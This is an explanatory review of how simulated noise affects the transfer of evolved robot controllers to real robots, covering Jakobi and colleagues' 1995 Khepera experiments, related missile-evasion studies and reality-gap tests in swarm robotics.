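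Jakobi and colleagues had more difficulty simulating interference between the infrared and ambient-light modes. They concluded that their approach would quickly become less feasible as a robot's interactions with its surroundings grew more complex, and they still recommended evolution on real robots for those cases.

The Sussex group thought its results vindicated the equations. The Rome group drew the opposite conclusion from its own work. In *Evolving mobile robots in simulated and real environments* (1995), Miglino, Lund and Nolfi argued that sampling the world through the robot's own sensors gives an accurate model. Neither group ran both kinds of simulator with the same networks, task and noise. Jakobi points out that they also measured success differently. Miglino and colleagues compared fitness scores in simulation and reality, while the Sussex group judged by eye how similar the behaviour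 looked.

Other transfers from the period suggest that the choice mattered less than either side thought. Jakobi and colleagues describe an experiment by Thompson, who evolved electronic controllers for a cumbersome robot using a rather crude sonar model with added noise. The controllers transferred well, with some discrepancies.

Two years later Jakobi stopped trying to make his simulation accurate. The task was to drive a Khepera down a corridor and turn left or right at a T-junction, depending on which side a light had shone from. Jakobi calculated the infrared readings from a table of 80 distances, worked out from the geometry of a 20 cm corridor, and a straight-line rule. The reading was at its maximum when the wall was near, zero when it was far, and fell steadily in between. He chose one constant in the geometry "fairly arbitrarily and without accurate measurement". The two distances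 at which the slope began and ended changed at random from one trial to the next, so no controller could depend on their exact values. On the real robot, one evolved controller made the correct turn in all 60 tests. This was only one controller on one task, but Jakobi got the result without a careful fit or a fine grid.

### Models learned from logged data

Later researchers tried to get the accuracy of recorded data without storing the whole table. In *Mobile Robot Simulation by Means of Acquired Neural Network Models*, Lee, Nehmzow and Hubbold (1998) trained a neural network to predict a robot's sensor readings from its location. The network models the sensors and does not control the robot.

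Kyriacou, Nehmzow and colleagues (2008), in *Accurate Robot Simulation through System Identification*, compared trained networks with Lund and Miglino's table, which estimates readings at unvisited places by interpolating between recorded ones. They accepted that both were highly accurate, even where a reading jumps suddenly, but objected that neither explains the readings. It is hard to tell from a trained network how location affects perception, and they did not consider interpolation to be real modelling because it does not generalise.

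Kyriacou and colleagues modelled a robot's laser range finder with polynomials. The robot, a wheeled Magellan Pro, wandered for about two hours round a 3.9 by 2.4 m arena of cardboard boxes while an overhead camera tracked it to within about 1 cm. They laid a 10 cm grid over the arena and fitted one polynomial to each grid point, giving the laser's range in every direction from there. The fitting procedure repeatedly adds the term that reduces the error most, then drops terms that contribute almost nothing. The example they print has 11 terms and replaces 360 stored values. It predicts a range of 1.98 m in one direction and 1.00 m in the opposite one.

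This is still a table, with a polynomial in each cell. It models only one room, because its input is the robot's position in the arena, not its distance from a wall. If someone moves a box, the polynomials for every point with a view of it are out of date. Kyriacou and colleagues accepted this limit, arguing that faithful simulation has to rest on data and so can only reproduce specific set-ups, which is nearly the opposite of the Sussex argument for equations. They also assumed, for the time being, that noise was small enough to leave out, which is much more reasonable for a laser than for Khepera's infrared sensors.

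Nehmzow, Kerr and Billings (2009), in *Accurate Robot Simulation*, reduced the number of models by fitting one to each of 12 ranges of the robot's heading, each 30° wide, instead of fitting them by location. Each model gave the laser reading as a polynomial in the robot's x and y position, and one had only four terms. They drove the robot along two new paths and compared the predictions with the real laser's readings. The average error was between 17 and 66 cm, depending on the path and the part of the laser's field of view, for readings that mostly lay within about 4 m.

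That is a large error for a robot that has to steer between boxes. A short polynomial changes smoothly with position, but a laser reading jumps when the beam passes the edge of a box. Nehmzow and colleagues showed that their models did significantly better than random guesses, which is a weak test. They did not compare the models with a look-up table built from the same log of about 1,400 samples, which would have been more informative.

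Evolutionary roboticists, meanwhile, continued to use sampled sensor models. *Evolutionary online behaviour learning and adaptation in real robots* (2017) describes experiments in a 1 m square arena for which the researchers modelled some of the simulated sensors from samples of the real ones, as the Rome group had done. In *Low-Cost Distance Sensor Characterization of Ultrasonic and Infrared* (2023), Van Scoy, Phan and colleagues characterised cheap infrared and ultrasonic distance sensors and programmed the results into their simulator to check how far it departed from the real system.

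## Zero, measured and doubled noise compared on the real robot

Jakobi and colleagues used their fitted simulator to test the Sussex advice on noise. They made five evolutionary runs for each of two tasks at each of the three noise levels, then tried the evolved controllers on a real Khepera.

### The tasks and the noise

In the first task, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible without hitting anything in a square arena with 50 cm sides and four cardboard cylinders. In the second, it had to reach a desk lamp from the opposite end of its arena.

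At the measured level, the simulator drew its random errors from a roughly bell-shaped distribution with the standard deviation recorded on the real robot. At the doubled level, the standard deviation was twice as large. If a sensor's measured standard deviation was 10 units, for example, about 95% of its errors lay within 20 units of zero at the measured level and within 40 units at the doubled level. The noise level applied to the sensors, the motors and the rest of the model together, so the effects of sensor noise and motor noise can't be separated in the results.

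Each run began with 64 random controllers and lasted 1,000 evaluations. Each evaluation consisted of two trials of 20 simulated seconds, and the controller's fitness was its average score. Obstacle avoiders started each trial at a random spot near the centre of the arena, facing a random direction. Light seekers always started from the same spot, and only the direction varied.

The genetic algorithm arranged the population on a grid, and each controller bred with one of its eight neighbours. This slows the spread of a controller that does well early, which might otherwise take over the population before many alternatives have evolved. The networks could gain or lose units and links as they evolved, and most ended up with 10 to 12 units.

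A thousand evaluations is a short search compared with the 8,000 controllers Floreano and Mondada tested in 100 generations, or the 30,000 the Rome group tested in its 1994 experiment. Many of the Sussex controllers were mediocre, and longer runs might have changed both the quality of the behaviour and the ranking of the noise levels.

### The two fitness functions

For obstacle avoidance, Jakobi and colleagues simplified the Lausanne formula to

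F = V (1 − √D).

V still rewards speed. They dropped the factor for keeping away from objects, because a robot has to avoid objects anyway to drive fast and straight in a cluttered arena.

They also changed D, the term for the difference between the wheel speeds. The older formula counted every difference as positive, so turning left and turning right both lowered the score. The new formula added up the signed differences and took the absolute value at the end, so left and right turns cancelled out. If a robot spends half its trial turning left with a wheel difference of 0.4 and the other half turning right by the same amount, the old formula gives a D of 0.4 and a factor 1 − √D of 0.37, while the new one gives a D of 0 and a factor of 1. A robot that turns left with that difference for the whole trial gets 0.37 under both formulas.

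The change was meant to produce robots that could turn in both directions, but it had limited success. Of the 15 obstacle avoiders, eight turned or looped in one direction only, five followed walls and two turned both ways.

For light seeking, the fitness was

F = 1 / Σ d_i²,

where d_i is the distance to the lamp at step i, and the sum runs over all 200 steps of a trial. A robot that stays 90 cm from the lamp throughout gets about a fifth of the score of one that drives straight at it at top speed and stops 10 cm away. Because the distances are squared, time spent far away costs the most, so arriving quickly matters more than stopping precisely.

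### Two marks for each controller

Jakobi and colleagues gave every evolved controller two scores out of 10. The behaviour score rated how closely and robustly the controller matched the ideal strategy in repeated simulation tests. The correspondence score rated how closely its behaviour on the real robot matched its behaviour in simulation.

To record the real robot's path, they fixed a black-and-white disc to its top, filmed it and used image processing to find its position and heading in every frame. They drew the path as a trail on the final frame, and the simulator drew the same kind of trail for the simulated robot.

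A controller can do well on one score and badly on the other. One light seeker evolved with measured noise scored only 5 for behaviour but 10 for correspondence, because it behaved so similarly in simulation and on the robot. Another, evolved without noise, scored 8 for behaviour and 4 for correspondence. Neither score directly measures how well a controller did its task on the real robot.

### The results

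For each group, the table lists the five controllers in the same order for both scores, so the first behaviour mark and the first correspondence mark belong to the same controller.

| Task | Simulated noise | Behaviour marks | Mean | Correspondence marks | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | Zero | 5, 3, 4, 3, 5 | 4.0 | 8, 7, 5, 7, 4 | 6.2 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Measured | 8, 5, 4, 6, 7 | 6.0 | 8, 9, 7, 9, 7 | 8.0 |
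| Obstacle avoidance | Doubled | 4, 8, 4, 5, 3 | 4.8 | 8, 8, 5, 6, 7 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking | Zero | 6, 4, 6, 8, 8 | 6.4 | 4, 6, 8, 4, 6 | 5.6 |
| Light seeking | Measured | 5, 8, 9, 7, 5 | 6.8 | 8, 6, 9, 6, 10 | 7.8 |
| Light seeking | Doubled | 7, 5, 3, 8, 6 | 5.8 | 2, 6, 7, 6, 6 | 5.4 |

Measured noise scored highest for both correspondence and behaviour in both tasks. For correspondence, it scored about 2 marks higher than zero noise and 1 to 2.5 marks higher than doubled noise. For behaviour, it scored 2 marks higher than zero noise in obstacle avoidance but only 0.4 higher in light seeking.

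Beside each mark, Jakobi and colleagues noted how the real behaviour differed from the simulated one. Seven of the ten controllers evolved without noise behaved more noisily on the robot than in simulation. Of the ten evolved with measured noise, six were a little noisier on the robot, three were very similar and one was "observably identical". Of the ten evolved with doubled noise, five were at least slightly less noisy on the robot, four were less responsive and one was much noisier.

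They saw correspondence as a matter of degree, and reported that they never found a controller whose real behaviour bore no resemblance to its simulated behaviour. This included the controllers evolved with no noise, which is a good result for the simulator. The experiment therefore measured how much noise improved a transfer that already partly worked.

### How much the marks can bear

With five runs in each group, one unusual controller can change a mean substantially. The clearest case is the doubled-noise light seeker with a correspondence mark of 2. Without it, the mean for doubled noise rises from 5.4 to 6.25, above zero noise but still well below measured noise. There is no good reason to exclude it, because such an experiment should detect complete failures on the robot, but this single run determines whether zero or doubled noise came last in that task.

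The ranges also overlap. The best obstacle avoider evolved without noise scored 8 for correspondence, higher than two of the five evolved with measured noise.

Luck in the evolutionary runs is a poor explanation for the advantage of measured noise in correspondence. There are 252 ways to split the ten correspondence marks for obstacle avoidance with zero and measured noise into two groups of five, and in 16 of them the second group totals 40 or more, as the measured-noise marks do. For light seeking, 18 of the 252 splits match the actual lead. Neither result is convincing alone, but the two tasks had separate runs, and a combined lead as large as the real one occurs in only about 1 in 130 pairs of splits. Comparing measured with doubled noise in the same way gives about 1 in 90.

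This calculation assumes the marks are reliable, but they are the weakest part of the experiment. Jakobi and colleagues marked the controllers themselves and describe no attempt to hide which noise level each one came from. Two of the three had argued since 1992 that simulators need noise. They had recommended both matching the robot's noise and adding more, so it is not clear which noisy level they would have favoured, but they plainly expected zero noise to do worst.

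The marking was also uneven. Nine controllers have the same comment, "a little noisier", but their correspondence marks range from 6 to 8. That spread is about as large as the gap between the group means.

In a footnote, Jakobi and colleagues wrote that an objective score might be possible but that it was not clear what it would look like. The similarity of two paths is hard to score objectively, but performance on the robot would have been easier. The light-seeking fitness needs only the distance to the lamp, which they could have measured from film of the robot, and the obstacle-avoidance fitness needs only the wheel speeds, which Khepera measures.

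More runs would have needed little computer time. An obstacle-avoidance run took about 40 minutes and a light-seeking run about an hour, so all thirty took roughly 25 hours on one workstation. Testing and marking every controller by hand probably took more of the group's time.

### Why the best level on both scores was a coincidence

Jakobi and colleagues rejected the conclusion that realistic noise produces better controllers and better transfer for the same reason. They wrote that the agreement between the two scores should probably not be regarded as "anything other than a coincidence".

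They explained the behaviour score, which depends only on what happens in the simulator, by how noise affects selection. Without noise, evolution tends to find brittle strategies that do extremely well from some starting positions and extremely badly from others. In an invented example, a brittle controller scores 0.9 in half its trials and 0.1 in the other half, while a steady one always scores 0.6. The steady controller has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.5, but with two trials per evaluation the brittle one has a one in four chance of scoring 0.9 both times and beating it. In a population with 20 such brittle controllers, about five would outrank the steady one.

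Moderate noise makes the brittle strategies fail more often, so fewer of them score well in both trials by luck. With too much noise, even a steady controller gets very different scores in two identical evaluations, which makes it harder to select. The best level lies in between and depends on the number of trials. If doubling the noise doubled the spread of the scores, the average would need eight trials instead of two to be as reliable as before. With that many trials, the doubled level might have produced the best behaviour, though each run would have taken about four times as long.

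Correspondence depends on how the simulated noise compares with the real robot's. If the experimenters had used a robot with much noisier sensors, the noise level that gave the best correspondence would have been higher, while the level that gave the best simulated behaviour would probably have been the same.

The coincidence may also be smaller than the table suggests. In light seeking, the five measured-noise controllers scored two marks more in total for behaviour than the five zero-noise ones, so marking one of them two points lower would have removed the lead. Much of the behaviour score also depends on the type of strategy evolution happened to find. The eight light seekers that could turn both ways averaged 7.6 for behaviour, and the other seven averaged 4.9. The zero-noise and measured-noise runs each produced three of the two-way turners, and the doubled-noise runs produced two.

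More recent work on software agents also suggests that the noise that suits learning can differ from the noise in the final environment. In 2025, MIT News described experiments in which an agent trained on a noise-free version of Pac-Man did better in a noisy version than an agent trained on the noisy version. The noise randomly changed how the game responded rather than altering sensor readings, so the result doesn't carry over directly to Khepera, but it is a counterexample to the rule that training conditions should always match test conditions.

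### The envelope-of-noise conjecture

The doubled level was also the closest the experiment came to testing the envelope-of-noise conjecture, the Sussex idea that adding more noise than was measured would blur a simulator's errors and so improve transfer. Across both tasks, the doubled-noise controllers averaged 6.1 for correspondence, worse than the 7.9 for measured noise and only slightly better than the 5.9 for zero noise.

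Jakobi and colleagues still thought their results gave the conjecture some inconclusive support. They noted that the simulator had known faults, because it treated the sensors as identical and used a single simple distribution of noise. Yet controllers evolved with the right amount of noise transferred well, so the noise may have hidden these faults.

The faults may just as well have been too small to matter in these two tasks. Telling the two explanations apart would require simulators with known errors of different sizes. For example, the experimenters could have made the simulated left-hand sensors read a fifth too high, evolved controllers at all three noise levels, and checked whether extra noise helped more than it had in the accurate simulator. The conjecture is about noise added on top of the measured amount, so a good result at the measured level supports only the weaker idea that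 some noise hides errors.

Correspondence is also an awkward measure for this conjecture. A light seeker that weaves in a very noisy simulator and then drives more smoothly on the real robot scores lower on correspondence, although it does its task at least as well. Five of the ten doubled-noise controllers were less noisy on the robot than in simulation. The four that were less responsive are a more serious concern, since all four were obstacle avoiders, and a robot that reacts late to a wall may hit it.

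By 1997 Jakobi had stopped comparing behaviour in simulation with behaviour on the real robot, and counted a transfer as successful if the controller reliably did its task on the robot. He noted that articles differed markedly on the right amount of noise and on what successful transfer meant. His later "minimal simulations" took the envelope idea much further than doubling the noise.

In the 1995 marks, whenever a controller evolved with measured noise behaved differently on the robot, it was a little noisier there. The simulator was probably missing some real variation, such as the differences between individual sensors. The best noise level for correspondence could therefore be somewhat above the measured one, perhaps 1.2 or 1.5 times as high, but the experiment tested nothing between the measured level and double that.

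### Simulators without noise, and a robot made of Lego

Other experiments from the early 1990s give only indirect evidence on the amount of noise. Mondada and Verschure (1993) also used Khepera, but with a learning algorithm that adjusted a single network instead of a population. Jakobi and colleagues report that the behaviour was qualitatively similar in simulation and on the robot, but significantly less robust on the robot, where the network needed far more learning steps to achieve reasonable results. They attribute this partly to the lack of noise in the simulation. This explanation fits the scores for zero noise, but without a second version of the simulator with noise, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference noise would have removed.

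Miglino, Nafasi and Taylor (1994) tested their simulator with and without noise. Using a very crude model of a small Lego robot, they evolved networks to make it touch as many squares of a grid as possible in a fixed time, then compared the performance of the simulated and real robots. The correlation between the two was 0.73 without noise and 0.79 with random noise added to the simulation. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, and this rose from about 53% to 62%.

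Miglino, Nafasi and Taylor concluded that the simulated and real robots behaved quite similarly, and some real ones did better than their simulated versions. Jakobi and colleagues, describing the same work, called the real robot's behaviour significantly different. Both descriptions can be right, because two robots can touch the same number of squares by completely different routes. A correlation between the counts is an even weaker test of similarity, because it would be perfect even if every real robot touched exactly half as many squares as its simulated version.

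### The 1990 experiments on mismatched noise

Before any of the Khepera experiments, a group at the US Naval Research Laboratory compared training and test conditions with different amounts of noise. *Simulation-Assisted Learning by Competition* (Ramsey, Grefenstette and Schultz, 1990) is about these differences. The group's journal article, *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition* (Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz, 1990), describes one such experiment in detail.

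The task was to steer a simulated plane away from a missile. A genetic algorithm evolved plans of up to 32 if–then rules, which used readings from six sensors to choose one of nine turning rates. A plan earned 1,000 points if the plane escaped and between 10 and 200 if it did not, with more the longer it survived. Each population had 100 plans, and each plan's fitness was its average score over 20 encounters.

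Grefenstette and colleagues set up two versions of the simulator, one with exact sensors and one with noise in the four sensors that tracked the missile. The noisy sensors had bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 10% of the sensor's range. For the missile's heading, this was 36°, so the plane could easily read a true heading of 66° as 90°. They trained plans in each version and tested them in both, with 20 runs of 200 generations for each combination.

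Plans trained with exact sensors did quite poorly when tested with noisy ones, while plans trained with noisy sensors lost no significant performance when tested with exact ones. Grefenstette and colleagues concluded that if a simulator can't match the target, being too irregular is better than being too regular, because a genetic algorithm will exploit any regularity in the simulator.

Their experiment on starting conditions gave a similar result. Plans trained against a missile that always started at the same distance, speed and heading got steadily worse as the tests varied those conditions more. Grefenstette and colleagues suggested that such plans might rely on timing, for example by waiting three steps and then turning hard right, which fails if the missile arrives at a different speed. Plans trained with varied starts worked across the whole range, but against the missile with the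 fixed start they were slightly less effective than the plans trained only on that start.

The 20 runs per combination make this a much larger experiment than the one at Sussex, and the computer scored every test. But its "real world" was a copy of the same simulator that differed only in its noise, so the tests could not reveal the simulator's other errors as a real robot would. The only test of excessive noise used a target with no sensor noise. Nobody trained plans at 20% noise for a target at 10%, which would have been closer to the doubled noise in the Sussex experiment.

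### Is too much noise safer than too little?

Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, summarised this early work in two rules, citing the Naval Research Laboratory group and Jakobi and colleagues. The first is that controllers will be better the closer the simulated noise is to the real noise. The second is that where a perfect match isn't possible, too much noise is better than too little, because learning algorithms may take advantage of spurious regularities.

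The 1995 marks support the first rule but give almost no support to the second. In obstacle avoidance, doubled noise scored 6.8 for correspondence and zero noise scored 6.2, a difference of three marks in total over five controllers. In light seeking, doubled noise scored 5.4 and zero noise scored 5.6, a difference of one mark in total. Zero and doubled noise miss the measured standard deviation by the same amount in opposite directions, so this is a fair comparison of too little noise with too much, and the two were about equally harmful.

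The disagreement with the 1990 result probably comes from what each group measured. Grefenstette and colleagues counted how often the plane escaped. A plan trained with noisy sensors could fly quite differently once the noise was gone and still escape just as often. The same change in behaviour would have lowered the Sussex correspondence score. If Jakobi and colleagues had scored their robots on the task itself, the doubled-noise controllers might well have outperformed the zero-noise ones, as Meeden's rule predicts.

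That would still leave the risk of a bad failure. Three controllers evolved with zero noise had a correspondence mark of 4, the lowest in that group. The lowest mark of all thirty was a 2, for a light-seeking controller evolved with doubled noise. It earned 7 for its behaviour in simulation but was "totally useless" on the real robot.

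## How controllers exploited too little noise and too much

Jakobi and colleagues blamed the simulator's noise level for two of their failures on the real robot, an obstacle avoider evolved without noise and the light seeker evolved with doubled noise. They concluded that when simulated noise differs significantly from real noise, "whole different classes of behaviours become available" that score well in simulation and necessarily fail in reality.

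### The obstacle avoider that turned exactly ninety degrees

The obstacle avoider came from the third zero-noise run. In simulation it circled the room for ever, turning exactly 90° each time, and scored well.

This loop depends on exact repetition. In a noise-free simulator that updates every 100 ms, the same situation always produces the same wheel commands for the same number of steps, so the robot always turns by the same angle. Four turns of 90° bring it back to its original heading, and if it misses the cylinders on one lap, it misses them on every lap.

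On the real Khepera the behaviour looked similar, but the turns were never exactly 90° and the robot could not settle into a loop. Its network also could not detect obstacles on one side. This did not matter in simulation as long as the loop kept obstacles away from that side, but the real robot wandered off the loop and hit them.

Jakobi and colleagues do not report how much the turns varied. If, for illustration, each turn had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2°, the heading error after n turns would have a standard deviation of 2√n degrees, because the variances add. That would be 4° after 4 turns and 10° after 25. On a loop with 30 cm sides, a heading error of 4° takes the robot 2 cm off course by the end of one side, and one of 10° takes it 5 cm off, nearly its own width.

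A constant error builds up faster than random errors. If one motor were slightly weak and every turn came out at 91°, the heading would be wrong by 4° after 4 turns and by 25° after 25. After a single lap, this robot would be indistinguishable from one with random errors of 2°. Jakobi and colleagues attributed the failure to variation, which is plausible because a real Khepera never responds exactly the same way twice, but a constant error would also have broken the loop. Their film showed the robot's heading in every frame, so measuring a long series of turns would have shown which kind of error caused the failure.

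Strategies that keep correcting themselves avoid this build-up. Jakobi wrote in 1997 that controllers using feedback tolerate both noise and inaccuracy far better than those that carry out a fixed movement. The 1995 correspondence marks loosely fit this claim. The five wall followers, which can steer by a wall, all scored 7 or more, while the eight controllers that turned or looped in one direction scored between 4 and 9.

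The short trials probably helped the loop too. In 20 seconds at top speed the robot covers 160 cm, which is one and a third laps of the 30 cm loop and about five turns. With random errors of 2° per turn, its heading would typically be off by only 4° or 5° at the end of a trial. Measured noise might therefore have done little to discourage such loops, and one of the five avoiders evolved with measured noise was a one-way looper. It scored 9 for correspondence, so the trouble came from combining an exact loop with a blind side, not from looping in one direction.

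"Necessarily fail" is also too strong for this controller. Its correspondence mark was 5, and its behaviour mark, from repeated tests in simulation, was only 4, so it was already mediocre in simulation and got worse on the robot.

### The light seeker that needed noise

The light seeker came from the first doubled-noise run. It used two light sensors, one on each side, each controlling the wheel on the opposite side. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg made this wiring famous with his imaginary vehicles. If the lamp is to the robot's left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel speeds up and the robot turns left, towards the lamp.

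The flaw appeared when the robot faced the lamp directly, because both sensors were then only just lit. The network received each reading in coarse bands, and light this weak fell in the lowest band, which gave the wheels no positive input. With little noise, the two readings never rose above that band at the same time, so the robot never got the signal to drive straight ahead. It jittered rapidly from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and occasionally backed into the rear wall.

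With doubled noise, random errors occasionally lifted both readings out of the lowest band at the same moment, and the robot drove forward. In the simulator, this produced near-optimal, though noisy, light seeking.

Jakobi and colleagues do not say how far the readings lay below the edge of the band, so the figures in the next table are illustrative. They are based on bell-shaped noise, drawn separately for each sensor at each step. The gap is the distance from the noise-free reading to the threshold, in measured standard deviations.

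| Gap to threshold | Measured noise: one sensor over | Measured noise: both over | Doubled noise: one sensor over | Doubled noise: both over | Increase for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.5% | 30.9% | 9.5% | 4 times |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% | 15.9% | 2.5% | about 50 times |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.0002% | 6.7% | 0.45% | about 2,400 times |

In the middle row, doubling the noise reduces the gap from two standard deviations to one, which makes a single sensor about seven times as likely to cross. The robot needs both sensors to cross together, so the sevenfold increase is squared. With doubled noise, both sensors cross together about five times in a 200-step trial, or once every four seconds. With measured noise, they do so about once every three minutes.

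Five forward pushes of one step each would move the robot only 4 cm in an arena 110 cm long, which is far from optimal. The evolved network must have had either a closer threshold or links between units that stretched each push over several steps. A closer threshold would also fit the real robot's slow progress, because with measured noise both sensors would still occasionally cross it at the same time.

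"Exploit" may suggest something cleverer than what happened. A small change to a weight or threshold might well have let the robot drive forward without noise. But with doubled noise in every trial, the robot already reached the lamp, so such a change would have added little fitness. The Sussex group had proposed extra noise to blur a simulator's faults, but here it hid the controller's inability to drive forward without noise.

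### Hit-or-miss strategies

Jakobi and colleagues called the brittle strategies that zero noise favoured "hit or miss" and argued that noise makes them far more likely to miss than to hit.

A hypothetical example shows why noise has this lopsided effect. Suppose that from one starting position a controller steers a robot past four cylinders, clearing each by half a millimetre. Without noise it succeeds every time. If noise shifts the path sideways before each cylinder by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the robot gets past each cylinder 52% of the time and past all four only 7% of the time.

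From another starting position, the path clips each cylinder by half a millimetre. Without noise the robot always fails from there, and with noise it gets past all four cylinders 5% of the time. That gain is much smaller than the 93-point drop in success that noise causes from the good start. A controller that clears every cylinder by 3 cm still succeeds more than 99% of the time with noise.

Even without noise, more trials from different starting positions would also expose a hit-or-miss strategy. In their 1990 missile-evasion experiments, Grefenstette and colleagues scored each plan on 20 encounters. Every tenth generation they retested the best 20 of the 100 plans on 100 random encounters each and took the winner as the current best plan. The retest takes 2,000 encounters, as many as an ordinary generation, so it makes a run about 10% longer. The Sussex group accepted that with more than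 two trials per evaluation, the fitness scores would have been a better guide to how good the behaviour was.

### Telling exploits, brittleness and mismatch apart

A controller that does well in simulation and badly on the robot may have one of three faults, and each needs a different remedy.

A simulator exploit scores well only because of a feature the real world lacks, such as perfectly repeatable turns. A brittle strategy works only from certain starting positions, even in the simulator, so its high score is mostly luck. In a mismatch, a sound strategy performs poorly on the real robot because the simulator modeled the sensors or motors incorrectly. For example, a controller that steers down a corridor by balancing its left and right readings drifts on a robot whose sensors differ.

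*Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* describes an apparent mismatch between simulated and real robot swarms. The real robots bunched together more than the simulated ones, mostly against the walls. The likely cause was friction, because the simulated robots slid along walls and past each other while the real ones got stuck. The four methods for evolving neural networks performed similarly on the real robots, and the more advanced ones gave no relevant improvement over the simplest.

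Rerunning the controller in simulation with one thing changed at a time can separate the three faults.

| Change in the rerun | Exploit of the noise level | Brittle strategy | Sensor mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| New starting positions, same noise | Score holds | Score swings between high and low | Score holds |
| Noise reset to the measured level | Score collapses from most starting positions | Score falls from some starting positions | Score roughly holds |
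| Measured noise, sensor model corrected to fit this robot | Score stays low | Score still depends on the starting position | Score falls as it did on the robot |

The ninety-degree turner and the light seeker should both fail in the second rerun, because measured noise would break the turner's loop and would rarely lift both of the light seeker's sensors over the threshold. A controller evolved with measured noise faces the same noise in the second rerun, so if it failed on the robot, that would point to brittleness, a mismatch or an exploit of some feature other than noise.

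Jakobi and colleagues reported no such rerun. They instead traced the light seeker's fault through its network, which is better evidence but practical only for small networks. A rerun of a hundred 20-second trials would have taken 20,000 simulated steps, or about two minutes at the speed of their obstacle-avoidance runs. Testing all thirty controllers at all three noise levels would have taken less than four hours.

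The three faults can overlap. The ninety-degree turner scored low for behaviour in repeated simulated tests, which suggests that it was also brittle. The swarm robots' friction problem would count as an exploit if selection had favoured controllers for sliding along the walls, and as a mismatch if the sliding was incidental.

A noise rerun also misses exploits unrelated to noise. Jakobi dealt with these in 1997 by dividing a simulation into a "base set", the interactions between robot and surroundings that it deliberately models, and "implementation aspects", the arbitrary details that fill the gaps. In his T-maze simulation, the robot jumped from one straight corridor to another at the junction, which left a false wall behind it. He made the sensor readings from that wall maximal in some trials, low in others and random in the rest, so a controller that used the wall could not score reliably.

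### The rerun test on modern robot swarms

Researchers in swarm robotics have since developed the rerun into a standard method. Ligot and Birattari (2018), in *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments*, designed controllers in one simulator model and tested them in another, which they called a "pseudo-reality". Scores dropped, and some controllers that had outperformed others in the first model did worse than them in the second, as also happens when controllers move to real robots. They argued that scores can drop this way even if reality is no more complex than the simulator.

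*Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms* used a pseudo-reality that differed from the original simulator only in its noise settings. Each controller drove a swarm of 20 simulated e-pucks ten times under each setting. This change alone was enough to create a performance gap.

Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, tested the method on 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies that had run them on real e-pucks. They compared each controller's real score with predictions from simulation. They calculated the error of each prediction as its difference from the real score, divided by the real score and then squared.

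For evolved neural networks, the original simulator had a median error of almost 26. If the prediction was too high, as it usually is, it was about six times the real score. One altered simulator reduced the median error to 1, or a prediction of twice the real score. For human-designed controllers, the error was below 0.1 in both simulators, so the neural networks depended much more on the details of their simulator.

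Rerunning controllers in the altered simulator can expose an inflated score, but it is a poor guide to which controller to put on the robot. Over 43,520 pairs, the altered simulator identified the better controller 54% of the time and the original simulator 47%, while guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

### One documented case of exploited noise

In 1997 Jakobi wrote that if noise is reliably present, controllers "can and will" evolve to use it. His evidence was the 1995 paper, which describes one such controller among the ten evolved with doubled noise. With one case in ten, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The 1995 paper also describes only one controller that exploited the absence of noise, so these examples don't show which kind of exploit evolves more readily.

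Later accounts made the result sound stronger. Schneider, Sklar and colleagues wrote in *Towards a methodology for describing the relationship between simulation and reality* that controllers evolved without noise or with much more noise than in reality failed on real robots. Most did not fail, and nine of the ten doubled-noise controllers had correspondence marks between 5 and 8.

By contrast, the 2007 review *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* reports an early finding that too much simulated noise is better than too little, because it encourages more general solutions.

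Exploits of noise should be rarer than exploits of its absence. In a noise-free simulator, every timed movement is executed exactly, so a controller can come to depend on that exactness in many ways. A controller can come to depend on noise only if random errors help it on average, and in most tasks they hurt.

The four doubled-noise obstacle avoiders that were less responsive on the robot may nevertheless have had a milder form of the light seeker's fault. Jakobi and colleagues do not explain the weaker response, but reliance on the extra noise would. If an avoider at a constant distance from a wall turns when a reading crosses a threshold two measured standard deviations away, doubled noise triggers the turn within five steps (half a second) 58% of the time, and measured noise 11% of the time. A controller tuned to the earlier trigger would turn late on the real robot. If that happened,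 half of the doubled-noise controllers relied on the extra noise to some extent, and the useless light seeker relied on it most.

Jakobi's remedy was to vary the noise level from one trial to the next, along with everything else in the simulator that might be wrong. If measured and doubled noise were equally likely in each trial, a light seeker that worked only with doubled noise would have a one in four chance of hiding its fault through two trials. With ten trials, the number Jakobi used for the T-maze, the chance falls to about one in a thousand. He also rescored both parents every time they bred, which made it harder for a controller to survive on one lucky evaluation.

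In the T-maze experiment, Jakobi varied the wheel speeds, the sensors' response and the shape of the maze between trials. The simulated corridors were 13 to 23 cm wide, yet the controller succeeded in all 20 real tests in an 11 cm corridor. But he kept the noise at roughly the real robot's level, so the experiment did not test his advice to vary it.

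## Independent, shared and "conservative" noise

The Sussex comparison changed only the size of the noise. Noise can also differ in where it enters the simulator, how the errors are distributed around the true value, whether several sensors err together, and whether an error lasts longer than one step. Two simulators can therefore add noise with the same standard deviation and still prepare a controller for quite different robots. In the 1990s Miglino, Lund and Nolfi argued that the form of the noise affected transfer to Khepera, as did Lisa Meeden, a computer scientist at Swarthmore College.

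### Where noise enters, and its shape

In his 2005 tutorial, Floreano lists three places to add noise: the wheel speeds the simulator computes, the robot's coordinates and the sensor values.

If a simulator adds an error of up to 5% of full scale to each infrared reading, the error on Khepera's scale of 0 to 1,023 is up to 51 units either way, wherever the robot is. The effect of an error in the robot's position depends on its distance from the wall. In the Sussex formula, a wall gives a reading of 113 at 5 cm, 367 at 4 cm and 1,005 at 3 cm, so moving the simulated robot by 1 mm changes the reading by about 25 units at 4 to 5 cm, about 64 units at 3 to 4 cm, and not at all in open space. The move also changes all eight readings together, as if the robot really stood 1 mm closer, whereas separate sensor errors can produce a set of readings that no real position would give.

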